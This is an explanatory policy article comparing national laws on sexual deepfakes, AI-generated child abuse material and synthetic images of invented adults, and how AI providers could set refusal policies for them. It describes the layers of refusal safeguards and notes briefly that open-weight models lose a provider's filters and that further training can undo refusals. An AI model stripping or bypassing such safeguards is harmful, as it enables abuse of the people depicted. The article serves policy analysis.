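# How AI refusal policies should vary with national law on sexual images, child protection and deepfakes

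## From a legal definition to a model's refusal

The refusal policy of an AI system that writes text or makes pictures is the set of rules that decide which requests it declines. A company that offers one system worldwide has to fit that policy to many bodies of law, and on sexual images those laws conflict. One example is a request for a realistic, sexually explicit image of an adult who does not exist. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but the ban covers only an "identifiable natural person", and an invented adult is not one. In South Korea, a bill would send the maker of the same image to prison for up to seven years if the figure could pass for a real person, as Jung reported in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (2026).

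The EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), but the Korean bill had only reached a parliamentary subcommittee by 11 August 2026, and no report of its passage had appeared by 5 December. An image that falls outside the EU ban may still be illegal in a member state, because national criminal law continues to apply and may punish things that the ban omits. A provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and makes it available, therefore has to ask which act a given law punishes and who commits it, because asking whether the image is "legal" tells it little.

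### Six elements of an offence

An offence involving sexual images has six elements: the person depicted, the manner of depiction, the prohibited conduct, the offender's state of mind, consent, and the available defences. Changing any one of them can turn a crime into a lawful act. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a research briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares how some fifteen jurisdictions treated sexual deepfakes of adults as of 28 August 2026. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording of a person, made or altered with AI. Sexual deepfakes of real people are a type of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent.

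Most of the adult offences in Bailie's comparison require the image to represent a real person. The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act concerns an identifiable person, meaning a real person whom others could recognise. New South Wales covers images of a "simulated person", but the offence still depends on whether the real person represented consented. By contrast, some legal definitions of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual depictions of children, do not require a real child. Northern Ireland's covers pictures of people who are, or appear to be, under 18. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1621* lists "computer-generated children" alongside children in its title. In June 2026 Korea's Constitutional Court upheld a minimum sentence of five years for distributing virtual child sexual material for profit, as 박 reported in *헌재 "'가상 아동 성착취물'도 징역 5년 이상, 합헌"* (2026). An image of an adult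 can therefore fall outside an offence because the person is fictional, while an image of a fictional child can still be illegal, so a fictional figure's apparent age can matter legally.

The manner of depiction mostly means realism and medium. Under the EU ban, the person's face, voice or body must be realistic but the setting need not be, so a lifelike figure in an impossible landscape counts and a cartoon does not. The ban names images, video and audio "or similar material". Written text is not listed, though the last phrase leaves some room to argue that it is covered. Under the Korean bill, the test is instead whether a viewer could mistake the figure for a real individual.

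National laws differ widely in the conduct they punish. Australian federal law punishes transmitting a sexual deepfake with up to six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made the image. The US federal offence is publishing or threatening to publish one. England and Wales punish creating the image or soliciting its creation. Korea punishes creation with up to seven years, and possessing, buying, saving or watching with up to three. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* reported that the September 2024 vote on possession and viewing was 241 to none, with eight abstentions. A law may also punish supplying the means, usually a nudification tool, which turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake intimate image.

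For a refusal policy, these distinctions matter more than the length of prison sentences. An image model helps create an image but usually plays no part in what happens to it afterwards. Refusing is a precaution where a law punishes only sharing, because no offence has yet happened when the request arrives. But where a law punishes creation, the user may be committing the offence through the model.

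The state of mind that the law requires ranges from purpose to carelessness. Ireland requires intent to cause harm, or recklessness about whether harm follows. Dutch law can apply to someone who distributes an image that they reasonably should have known was made without the consent of the person portrayed. Bailie notes that several countries have introduced creation offences that require no proof of motive, such as a wish to humiliate someone.

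Those offences depend on consent instead. In England and Wales, someone who reasonably believed that the other person consented has committed no offence. The EU ban is stricter, requiring explicit consent to the particular generation or manipulation, so a person who agreed to a photograph has not agreed to an altered version of it. The EU's parallel ban on systems that make CSAM has no consent exception. An invented adult cannot consent or refuse, so an offence based on consent fits the opening request badly. The Korean bill's sponsors had to justify it on other grounds, citing sexual humiliation or disgust and the difficulty of telling virtual people from real ones.

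Summaries of a legal definition most often omit the defences. EU law leaves room for a "without right" defence under national law, which can protect police who handle CSAM in an investigation. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, apply the same reasoning to red-teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave. Without such a defence, a company that tests whether its own model can produce illegal material risks committing the offence it is trying to prevent. The recitals also leave room for medical uses, including emergencies in which the patient cannot consent.

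### A user's crime, a platform's duty and a provider's duty

The criminal offences in Bailie's comparison apply mainly to people who make, share or keep an image. These offences do not by themselves require anyone to build a system that refuses requests for such images. Rules on complicity may apply to a company that knowingly helps an offender, but that is a separate claim and probably harder to prove.

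A platform has to take down an image already in circulation, or limit its spread, whether or not the police ever find the person who made it. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, reports that Korean police counted 1,553 deepfake-related offences in a 2025 crackdown. By August 2026 more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos were up for review at the country's media regulator, already more than in the whole of the previous year, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). The ratio between these figures means little, because one offence can involve many videos and the years differ. But unlike a prosecutor, a regulator that reviews content can act on a video without a suspect. Officials at the forum that Jung covered said both criminal enforcement and content regulation were struggling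 with overseas platforms and easy-to-use AI tools.

Removal comes after the harm has begun, which was the argument for a duty that applies earlier. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, an April 2026 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, noted that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, primarily deals with how such content spreads. The group, which campaigns on automated systems, backed a ban on the systems that generate the content.

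A provider's duty concerns the tool and applies before anyone uses it to make an image. In the EU version, a provider may not market a system whose purpose is to make NCII or CSAM, or a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents prohibited output. The regulation is more lenient toward deployers, its term for those who use an AI system under their own authority. It prohibits them only from using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output is not a violation. Criminal prosecution also remains possible, subject to the rule against punishing the same conduct twice.

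A single company can owe more than one of these duties. For example, a company that builds an image generator into its large social network both makes and hosts images. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reported that, on the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep apps that make non-consensual sexualised images from spreading on their platforms. Those questions extended scrutiny to the tools platforms carry, whereas removal rules had mostly dealt with images.

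Because the duties are separate, a criminal code is a poor guide to what a model must refuse. The Korean bill, for example, in the form Jung describes, would punish people who make, distribute, possess or watch the material, but his account mentions no duty on the company whose model produced it. That company might still have strong reasons to refuse Korean users, including the risk that they would go to prison. But refusing would be the company's choice, while a provider that must meet a safeguard duty has much less choice.

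### Where a refusal can sit

Several parts of a system can produce what a user sees as a single refusal. The European Union's regulation lists measures that could count as safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, guardrails on prompts, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. These measures fall into roughly five layers.

The earliest point at which a provider can intervene is the training data, by removing sexual images, or images of children in sexual contexts, before the model learns from them. This weakens the model's ability to produce such images but does not reliably remove it, since a model can combine things it learned separately. The model also loses some legitimate knowledge, such as anatomy.

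The next step is refusal training, in which the provider trains the model further on example requests paired with the responses it wants, so that the model learns to decline certain requests. This learned tendency generalises imperfectly, so the model may decline a harmless request that resembles a prohibited one, or comply with a prohibited one in unfamiliar wording.

System instructions are text that the provider or a business customer places ahead of the user's request each time the model runs. They can state a rule in ordinary language, and the provider or customer can change it in minutes without retraining the model. How well they work depends on how well the model follows instructions.

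Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that score material for a category such as nudity or apparent age. An input classifier scores the request before the model receives it, and an output classifier scores the result before the user sees it. The provider sets a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more prohibited material but also more lawful material.

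Account rules set who may use a function. They include age checks, limits by country, terms of use, and suspensions for people who repeatedly ask for prohibited material. This is the only layer at which a provider can readily respond to a pattern of behaviour spread over weeks.

These layers cannot test all six elements equally well. A classifier can estimate realism, nudity and apparent age, with errors, but it cannot determine consent from a picture. Identity can be tested only in part. A system may recognise a celebrity's name, or treat an uploaded photograph as a sign that a real person is involved, but a private individual's face looks much like an invented one. Courts have trouble with identity too. Jung recounts that a court in Goyang, near Seoul, acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-generated nude images because the evidence did not establish whether any real victim existed. A refusal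 policy therefore has to rely on indirect signs of the legal facts. For example, a provider might decline every sexual alteration of an uploaded photograph because its system cannot check consent. But under the EU regulation, anyone who markets a system intended for intimate images of real people should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

Some layers are also easier to vary by country than others. Data cleaning and refusal training shape the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and every user of that model gets the same weights. Instructions, classifiers and account rules are applied to each request separately, so a provider can set them differently for South Korea and France.

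That flexibility lasts only while the provider runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and then run or alter them. The downloaded model keeps the effects of data cleaning and refusal training, although further training can undo the refusals. The download does not carry over the provider's instructions, classifiers and account rules. The provider can publish recommended versions of these, but the person running the model decides whether to use them. After release, the provider still controls its own hosted service and the contents of its next model. It can also write restrictions into the licence, but these bind people only as far as someone enforces them. The EU regulation makes some allowance for this loss of control. It suggests that providers with effective control, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. Its standard for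 corrective measures is what is reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it gives open-source release as an example.

### The same everywhere, or local

The common minimum is the set of refusals that a provider applies in every country, regardless of local law. A country rule adds or lifts a refusal for one jurisdiction. The bluntest way to apply a country rule is geoblocking, which switches a function off for users who appear to be in a given country. The central question is which refusals belong in the common minimum and which should follow local law.

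A provider that bases its common minimum on the strictest law will refuse requests that are lawful and harmless where the user lives, and will in effect let one legislature set the limits for adults in every other country. If it instead follows only local law, it will make images in one country that are a crime to possess in another, and files cross borders easily. For the invented adult, a provider could refuse everyone, or refuse only users in Korea if the bill passes. The second option requires instructions, classifiers or account rules that the provider runs itself, and the provider cannot impose these on a model that people have already downloaded.

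## South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes

As of 5 December 2026, Article 14-2 of South Korea's Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of a real adult against that person's will, even if nobody else sees it. A second statute, the Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses (the "youth act"), deals with minors and also covers drawn or generated figures. Neither statute covers realistic images of adults who do not exist, and a pending bill on fictional people is meant to close that gap.

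### The offence of 2020

Before 2020, South Korea had no offence written for sexual deepfakes, so prosecutors relied on obscenity law, which fitted badly. In April 2017, a man sent an anonymous image-maker a photograph of a 20-year-old woman he knew, with her name, age and address, and asked for a sexual composite. Prosecutors charged him with inciting the production of an obscene picture. The Supreme Court (대법원) overturned the convictions in the case in *2020도1669* (2023). One weakness of the Criminal Act's obscenity offences is that they apply to pictures, films and other objects, and a digital file may be none of these. 이 (2024) makes this point in *성폭력처벌법 제14조의2 허위영상물에 해당하지 않는 딥페이크(Deepfake) 음란물에 대한 형사법적 대응 방안*, a law-journal article on deepfakes that fall outside Article 14-2 of the sexual violence punishment law.

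Parliament created Article 14-2 in March 2020. It set a penalty of up to five years in prison for making or distributing a sexual deepfake of a specific person, or up to seven if the offender acted for profit, according to Cho's *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites*. Until parliament later changed the rule, making one was an offence only if the maker intended to distribute it, according to CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos*.

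The law also did not punish people for watching sexual deepfakes. Jo and Jang described this gap in *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*, using the case of a man who had put his former girlfriend's face on another body and posted the videos on Instagram. In May 2020, Korea had made it a crime to possess or watch genuine sexual footage filmed against someone's will. For more than four years, then, a person could go to prison for watching a hidden-camera video of a woman but not for watching a deepfake of her.

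### The Telegram cases and the 2024 amendment

A run of cases in 2024, several of them on the messaging service Telegram, created pressure for change. One involved fake sexual images of dozens of women, including graduates of Seoul National University. The Korea Times' *Main perpetrator in 'SNU Nth Room' case sentenced to 10 years* (2024) reported that a court sentenced the main offender, a 39-year-old man, to ten years at his first trial. Another case involved a group chat with about 1,200 participants that targeted mostly students and alumni of Inha University. According to Asia Economy's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate*, its members shared the women's contact details and student numbers and posted faked recordings of their voices. By August similar cases had surfaced among schoolchildren. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for the Gyeonggi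 Women and Family Foundation, found that both victims and offenders were concentrated in their teens and twenties.

Parliament passed the amendment on 26 September 2024, and it took effect on 16 October. It removed the intent-to-distribute requirement and raised the maximum penalty for making or distributing a sexual deepfake to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $36,000). It also made it an offence to possess, buy, save or watch one, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. In November the government added a plan to make platforms remove illegal material within 24 hours of a request from the media regulator, as The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults* (2024) reported.

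It is hard to tell from the figures whether any of this deterred people. Three bodies have published counts, and their numbers do not form one series:

- The state-funded Korean Women's Development Institute counted 31 reported deepfake sex crimes in 2020 and 550 in 2024, Jung reports.
- The 1,553 deepfake offences in the 2025 police crackdown made up 35.2 percent of the online sex crimes detected, just ahead of child sexual exploitation material at 34.3 percent, according to 고 (2026), in *디지털성범죄 법제도, 사후 규율→선제적 대응으로 바뀌어야*.
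- The Korea Communications Standards Commission, the media regulator, received 7,187 deepfake sex videos for review in 2023, 23,109 in 2024 and 15,808 in 2025, The Korea Herald reported. It then received 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026.

The regulator's count fell in the first full year of the new law, but if the 2026 pace continues, this year's total would be about 26,000, above the 2024 peak. Increased reporting may explain part of any rise.

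The youth of the suspects is a more consistent finding. In the 2025 crackdown, police caught 3,557 people for online sexual offences of all kinds, and 1,761 of them were teenagers. (Jung gives the share as 47.6 percent, but those counts make it 49.5.) Among deepfake suspects, more than 90 percent were in their teens or twenties. At the August 2026 forum that Jung covered, Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said many young suspects claimed they had not realised the offence was serious. Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession* reported that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had made much the same complaint when the cabinet approved the amendment. A seven-year maximum sentence probably does little to deter a 15-year-old who does not know it exists and would go through the juvenile system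 anyway. That user would see an AI refusal before committing the offence, but only on a service that refuses such requests.

### Article 14-2, element by element

The core offence is to edit, combine or process a photograph, video or sound recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The wording doesn't mention AI or realism, so a crude cut-and-paste edit can qualify, whereas the EU ban on AI systems requires a realistic likeness. The offence does not cover written text.

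The person shown must be real and, in practice, identifiable. 이 explains that investigators first check whether they can identify a victim in the image, and that they usually stop treating the case as a sexual offence if the face is missing or does not match. This can happen even when the maker started from a real photograph, because the software may have altered the face beyond recognition. Friends and classmates may still know who is meant, since offenders often post the victim's name, school or workplace with the image. New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea* describes a doctoral student whose fake images circulated on Telegram with her name and contact details.

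The law's terms "editing", "combining" and "processing" all presuppose an existing recording of the person. They cover a nudification tool, since the user uploads a photograph. They apply less clearly when a user types a celebrity's name and gets a new image from a model that learned the face in training. A court could treat the training photographs as the source, or it could find that nobody edited anything. None of the judgments discussed here resolves this question.

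Whether an image has a sexual form depends on the standards of an average member of society. The Constitutional Court applied that test to the same phrase, "sexual desire or shame", in the older offence of filming someone's body without consent. It judged shame by the standards of an average person of the victim's age and sex. Nudity easily meets the test, but other images can fail it, however much they distress the person shown. An official in Seoul's Guro district used AI to make "couple photos" of himself with a female employee and posted them as his profile picture. She reported deep sexual humiliation, but police decided in March 2026 that he had committed no sex crime, according to Financial News' *Civil servant used AI to create 'couple photo' with female colleague* (2026).

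Making a sexual deepfake against the depicted person's will is an offence. Even if the person agreed to the editing, those who distribute or keep the image can commit an offence if the person later objects to its distribution. A provider that obtained consent when the image was made would therefore not know whether the user may share it later.

Late in the bill's passage, members of the National Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee disagreed over whether the provision on possession and viewing should include the word "knowingly". Asia Economy reported that one side feared that without the word, the law could punish people who had stored a file without realising what it was. The other side argued that the wording could clash with the existing legal system. The provision in force does not contain the word, although the youth act's possession offence does.

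The omission probably matters less than the argument suggested. Korean criminal law requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise, and 대법원's *2026도541* (2026), a Supreme Court judgment of 30 April, describes possession as starting when a person holds the file knowing what it is. The omission may change the evidence needed, because prosecutors can more easily argue that someone who joined a chat room devoted to deepfakes accepted the risk that the files contained them.

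The same judgment applied the possession offence to files saved before possession became a crime on 16 October 2024. The defendant had saved 195 fake images on his phone in 2019 and 2020, and police seized them in December 2024. An appeal court acquitted him on this count because he had done nothing new with the files since the law changed. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that possession is a continuing offence, so he could be punished for the two months he kept the files after the change, but not for the years before it. This reasoning seems to cover a gallery that a user still controls on an image service.

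Article 14-2 lists no defences of its own. A journalist, researcher or safety tester would have to rely on the Criminal Act's general exception for justifiable acts, which is less certain than an exemption written into the article.

### Minors, real and invented

The youth act protects everyone under 19. It defines sexual exploitation material as images, video or games showing sexual acts by an actual child or youth, a person who can clearly be recognised as one, or an "expression" (표현물) that can clearly be recognised as one. The last category includes drawings and generated images. Producing such material carries a sentence of five years to life in prison (대법원, *2025도7992*, 2025). Buying it, or knowingly possessing or watching it, carries at least one year in prison, with no option of a fine.

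The law therefore applies even when the child is fictional. A court in Busan sentenced a man in his forties to two and a half years for using AI to produce sexual images of minors who did not exist, although police had confiscated everything before he could distribute it. He had argued that the court should first examine whether the law covered fictional children, according to Asia Economy's *Man in His 40s Sentenced to 2 Years and 6 Months*. The sentence is half the statutory minimum, a reduction Korean judges can make when they find mitigating circumstances.

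The Constitutional Court has twice declined to exempt virtual characters. In 2015 it upheld an earlier version of the definition by five votes to four, and in June 2026 it upheld the five-year minimum sentence for distributing virtual material for profit.

In 대법원's *2024도17801* (2025), prosecutors charged a defendant with producing child sexual exploitation material for making sexual composites from photographs of a real minor. The Supreme Court held that no actual child "appears" in a composite or a deepfake, because the maker created the image of the child. The material therefore counts only if it passes the test for expressions, which requires it to show sexual acts by a figure clearly recognisable as a minor. Judges should weigh everything they know about the image, including the figure's looks and physical development, the real person's age and identity, how the image came about, and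 its background and setting.

The composites in that case did not meet the test, so the court let stand a conviction under Article 14-2, which has a seven-year maximum, rather than one for an offence with a five-year minimum. The court said little about which factor was decisive, so the ruling offers little guidance for later cases. Herald Business reported that a court in Cheonan similarly acquitted a man in his twenties of possessing child sexual exploitation material after he paid 20,000 won for composites that put the faces of underage celebrities on photographs of other women.

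Together, these rules have an odd result: someone who makes a sexual image of a wholly invented child can face a heavier penalty than someone who misuses a real child's photograph. This happens because the definition depends on what the image depicts much more than on whom it hurts. Article 14-2 partly closes this gap for real victims, since it has no age limit.

### The Goyang acquittal

For images of adults, by contrast, the law requires a real victim. The man acquitted in Goyang had argued through his lawyer that the women in the images were virtual. The court could acquit him without accepting that argument, because Article 14-2 requires the prosecution to prove that the images show a person and that someone made them against that person's will. Without an identified victim, it could prove neither. Some of the women may still have been real and never found out about the images.

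Obscenity law could also apply to such images. 이 had already concluded in December 2024 that images of wholly virtual adults fall outside Article 14-2, leaving only the obscenity offences, under which distribution carries up to one year in prison. An obscenity conviction does not put the offender on the sex-offender register, and the woman in the picture does not count as a victim with a right to support, such as help getting the images deleted. She would still have no such right if she later came forward but could not prove that her face was the source.

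### The bill on fictional people

Huh Young and nine other lawmakers from the ruling Democratic Party introduced the bill to deal with cases like Goyang. It covers sexually explicit AI material showing invented people whom a viewer could take for real. According to Jung, it would punish creating such a figure as well as editing, combining or processing one. Article 14-2 does not list "create", so adding it would remove the doubt about whether the law covers images made without a source photograph. The penalties would match those of Article 14-2. The bill was still in subcommittee at the last report, in August 2026, so it is not law.

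The best argument for punishing the realistic image itself is that it would remove the need to identify a victim. If police and viewers cannot tell an invented woman from a real one, every offender can claim in defence that she does not exist, including those who started from a real photograph. 이 warns that people could exploit this deliberately by altering a victim's face until forensic tools can no longer recover the original.

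Jung reports no opposition to the bill, but existing law suggests several objections. The bill copies its penalties from an offence against a person and applies them to images that may not depict a real person. Even 이, who wants the law widened to cover images made from a real person's photograph whether or not strangers could recognise her, would leave wholly virtual figures to obscenity law.

The bill's penalty for viewing is a bigger problem. Prosecutors can act on ordinary obscene material featuring adults only if someone distributes it, as Asia Economy noted in its report on the Busan case, so watching a film of real, consenting actors is not an offence. Under the bill, a person could get three years in prison for watching a generated video that depicts no real person.

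The phrase "could be mistaken for a real individual" also leaves unclear whether a judge should imagine a careful viewer or a hurried one, and whether a visible AI label would exempt an image from the law. Providers tend to respond to vague rules by refusing too much. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025), a study of AI laws and chatbots in six jurisdictions including Korea, cites earlier findings that broad and vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech.

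이's narrower version still requires a victim, which makes the long sentences easier to defend. But it would not have changed much in Goyang, because prosecutors would still have had to show that the images were made from a real photograph. The narrower law would sometimes fail to convict people who abused a real woman's picture, while the broader one would convict some people who harmed no identifiable person. Seven years is a harsh sentence for the second group, and a bill with much lower penalties for admittedly fictional figures would be easier to justify.

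### What a provider can and cannot read off this law

| Subject of the sexual image | Making it | Possessing or watching it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real adult, against their will | Up to 7 years | Up to 3 years | In force since 16 October 2024 |
| Minor, or figure clearly recognisable as one, in sexual acts | 5 years to life | At least 1 year | In force |
| Invented adult who could pass for real | No specific offence; distribution can be obscenity, up to 1 year | No offence | In force |
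| The same invented adult, under the bill | Up to 7 years | Up to 3 years | Proposed only |

The law is fairly clear about images of real people. A user in Korea who asks a model to sexualise someone's photograph without that person's consent is trying to commit an offence, and since October 2024 this has been true even if the user promises to keep the picture private. The only dependable way for a provider to avoid taking part is to decline all requests to sexualise photographs of real people, though this also blocks some lawful uses, such as a couple altering their own pictures.

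South Korea's youth act covers people under 19, so a refusal rule that treats 18-year-olds as adults is too narrow there. When deciding whether an image shows a minor, the Supreme Court considers setting and origin as well as the body. A classifier that only estimates age from a face therefore misses part of what a Korean judge would consider. The wording of the request may provide some of that information, for instance if the user describes the figure as a school pupil.

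For now, providers can choose whether to generate sexual images of invented adults. A private image of a fictional adult is not itself an offence under Article 14-2, though a provider has reason to refuse if its users are likely to share the results. If the bill passes, the provider would need a rule for South Korea that depends on whether a viewer would mistake the fictional adult for a real person, which a classifier can only estimate.

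Neither offence requires a provider to refuse requests. The defendants in the cases above were individuals who made, commissioned, bought, shared or kept images, so the cases do not settle whether a company "makes" a deepfake when its model carries out a user's instruction. South Korea's AI Basic Act and the country's ban on election deepfakes are separate from these offences.

The government's newest plans are also aimed elsewhere, at websites for sexual exploitation material. 서울신문's *성 착취물 사이트 개설만 해도 처벌* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government proposed to punish people for merely opening such a site, to let investigators break into the sites and delete the originals, and to cut off their advertising and freeze their accounts. Part of the reason is that Korean authorities have little power over foreign companies. Police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services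 and platforms and got answers to about 58 percent of them, and a regulator at the forum that Jung covered said that overseas sites rarely comply when asked to remove content. The regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block a site, but the original stays online. An AI company abroad that ignored Article 14-2 might therefore face little enforcement from Korean authorities, while its Korean users would still be liable for every image they made.

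## Sexual images of adults: consent, intent and public decency

Laws on sexual images of adults rest on two ideas of harm. A consent-based law treats the image as a wrong against the person it shows, so whether the image is criminal depends on whether that person agreed to it. A decency-based law treats the image as an offence against public morals, so it can be criminal even if the person shown agreed to it or is not real.

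Many legal systems have both laws based on consent and laws based on what an image shows. South Korea applies Article 14-2 to images of real people and obscenity law to the rest. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide to the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, describes new offences of taking or copying an intimate photograph without consent. The Act also widens the bans on pornography that depicts strangulation or incest, which apply even if everyone involved consented.

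### Creating an image or sharing it

In England and Wales, it is an offence in itself to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film. The offence is in UK Parliament's *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. UK Government's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought it into force on 6 February 2026.

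Prosecutors do not have to prove a motive. An earlier draft, in amendments to the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, included an offence requiring an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, which would have been hard to prove against someone who kept the picture to himself.

Requesting such an image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the recipient is. The wording refers to requests made to "persons", so it fits someone who commissions an image in a chat group better than someone who prompts a model. The person prompting a model is more likely to face the creation offence. But if the model refuses, no image is created. The English law of attempts does not cover offences that only magistrates' courts can try, and Bailie says the creation offence is one of these, so the user may have committed no crime.

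In the US, the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without consent, if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. The prosecution must also prove that the image does not show something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that publication caused harm or was meant to. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate offence if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The Act does not criminalise making a forgery and keeping it private.

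The Act does not define "publish". Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that a court might decide that sending an image to one person by direct message is not publishing. But it also notes that a federal court took a broader view of direct messages in a case under another section of the same statute.

Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that James Strahler got 15 years in the first sentencing in a case under the Act, which sets a two-year maximum for publishing an image of an adult. His cybercrimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a court would give someone who posted one fake image.

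Some US states go further than the federal Act. The Florida Senate's *2026 Florida Statutes* (2026) make it a felony to wilfully generate a realistic sexual depiction of an identifiable person without consent, or to solicit one. Prosecutors do not have to prove harm, and labelling the image as fake is no defence.

Australia is divided in a similar way, partly for constitutional reasons. Its federal parliament has power over telecommunications, while most criminal law belongs to the states. The offence that the Australian Parliament (2024) rewrote therefore covers only material transmitted over a "carriage service", such as the internet or a phone network. Mondaq's *AI sexual deepfake images and audio laws offences and penalties* notes that this excludes a deepfake that its maker never distributes. New South Wales has filled the gap with a production offence, which also covers sexual audio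 made to sound like a real person. NSW Government's *Commencement Proclamation* (2025) set 16 February 2026 as the offence's starting date.

Canada's penalties are heavier, but its offence does not cover creating an image. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) punishes anyone who publishes, distributes, sells or advertises an intimate image knowing that the person depicted did not consent, or being reckless about whether they did. The Department of Justice Canada's *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16* (2026) records that the 2026 reform raised the maximum sentence from five years to ten. The reform also extended the definition of an intimate image to AI-generated depictions that viewers are likely to mistake for recordings. The older definition covered only a "visual recording of a person", which made deepfakes awkward to prosecute. Nova Scotia Courts described one such case, involving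 faces taken from social media, as unique.

The Dutch criminal code already banned making a sexual image of someone without that person's knowledge or consent, and in November 2023 the Amsterdam District Court applied the ban to a deepfake video for the first time. The court sentenced the man who made and distributed the video to 180 hours of community service, according to Fedorczyk in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*.

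EU law requires less. The 2024 *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* obliges member states to punish people who produce or alter sexual material of someone and then make it public without that person's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. States have until June 2027 to comply and may adopt stricter rules.

Fedorczyk, a legal scholar at Oxford, finds several gaps in this minimum. It does not cover creating a deepfake privately, and probably does not cover sending one to a few people or only to the victim. It may also not cover forwarding another person's deepfake, because the text says "producing" and "subsequently" publishing. She proposes closing that last gap by reading the directive's separate rule on intimate images to include fakes. The Dutch case shows that an act the directive omits can still be illegal in an EU country, so a provider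 cannot assume such acts are lawful until national laws settle the point.

The table covers laws on images of adults. All of them were in force by autumn 2026 except the directive, which takes effect through national laws.

| Law | Conduct | Required intent | Consent standard | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Creating or requesting | Intentional act; no motive needed | No consent and no reasonable belief in it | 6 months |
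| US, federal | Publishing or threatening to publish | Knowing publication, with harm intended or caused; threats need a purpose such as coercion | Voluntary authorisation; agreeing to creation is not agreeing to publication | 2 years; 18 months for threats involving deepfakes |
| Florida | Generating or soliciting | Wilful generation; no harm needed | No consent | 5 years |
| Australia, federal | Transmitting | Knowledge of the lack of consent, or recklessness about it | No consent to transmission | 6 years; 7 if the sender made the image |
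| New South Wales | Producing, sharing or threatening to share | Intentional act | No consent | 3 years |
| Canada | Publishing, distributing or threatening to | Knowing act | Knowledge of the lack of consent, or recklessness about it | 10 years |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing; distributing | Deliberate production; a distributor need only have had reason to know | No consent | 1 year; 2 for distribution |
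| EU directive | Making accessible to the public, or threatening to | Intentional act, likely to cause serious harm | No consent | Set nationally; must be at least 1 year |

Canada has the longest maximum sentence in the table, but a user there who makes an image and doesn't share it commits no offence under this provision. In England, where the maximum is six months, the user commits the offence as soon as the model delivers the image.

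### Removal within 48 hours

Where the law punishes only sharing, victims depend heavily on getting images taken down. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A victim can request removal without a court order by sending a signed request that locates the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty.

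Britain's 2026 Act also sets a 48-hour limit after a report. Canada's 48-hour limit starts much later. Under the Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), a court that finds an offence must order whoever runs the computer system to delete the image within 48 hours of the order.

The American Act's criminal provisions distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only the former. The Congressional Research Service sets out an argument that the removal duty therefore excludes deepfakes, and another reading that includes them. The latter reading seems more convincing, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

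The Act also makes removal the safer choice when a platform is unsure whether an image is lawful. The platform has immunity if it takes down a lawful image in good faith but risks enforcement if it leaves an unlawful one up. Platforms will probably remove some lawful images as a result.

Removal duties give a company no direct reason to make its image generator refuse requests, unless the company also runs a social network and would have to take down images its own model produced.

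### What counts as "intimate"

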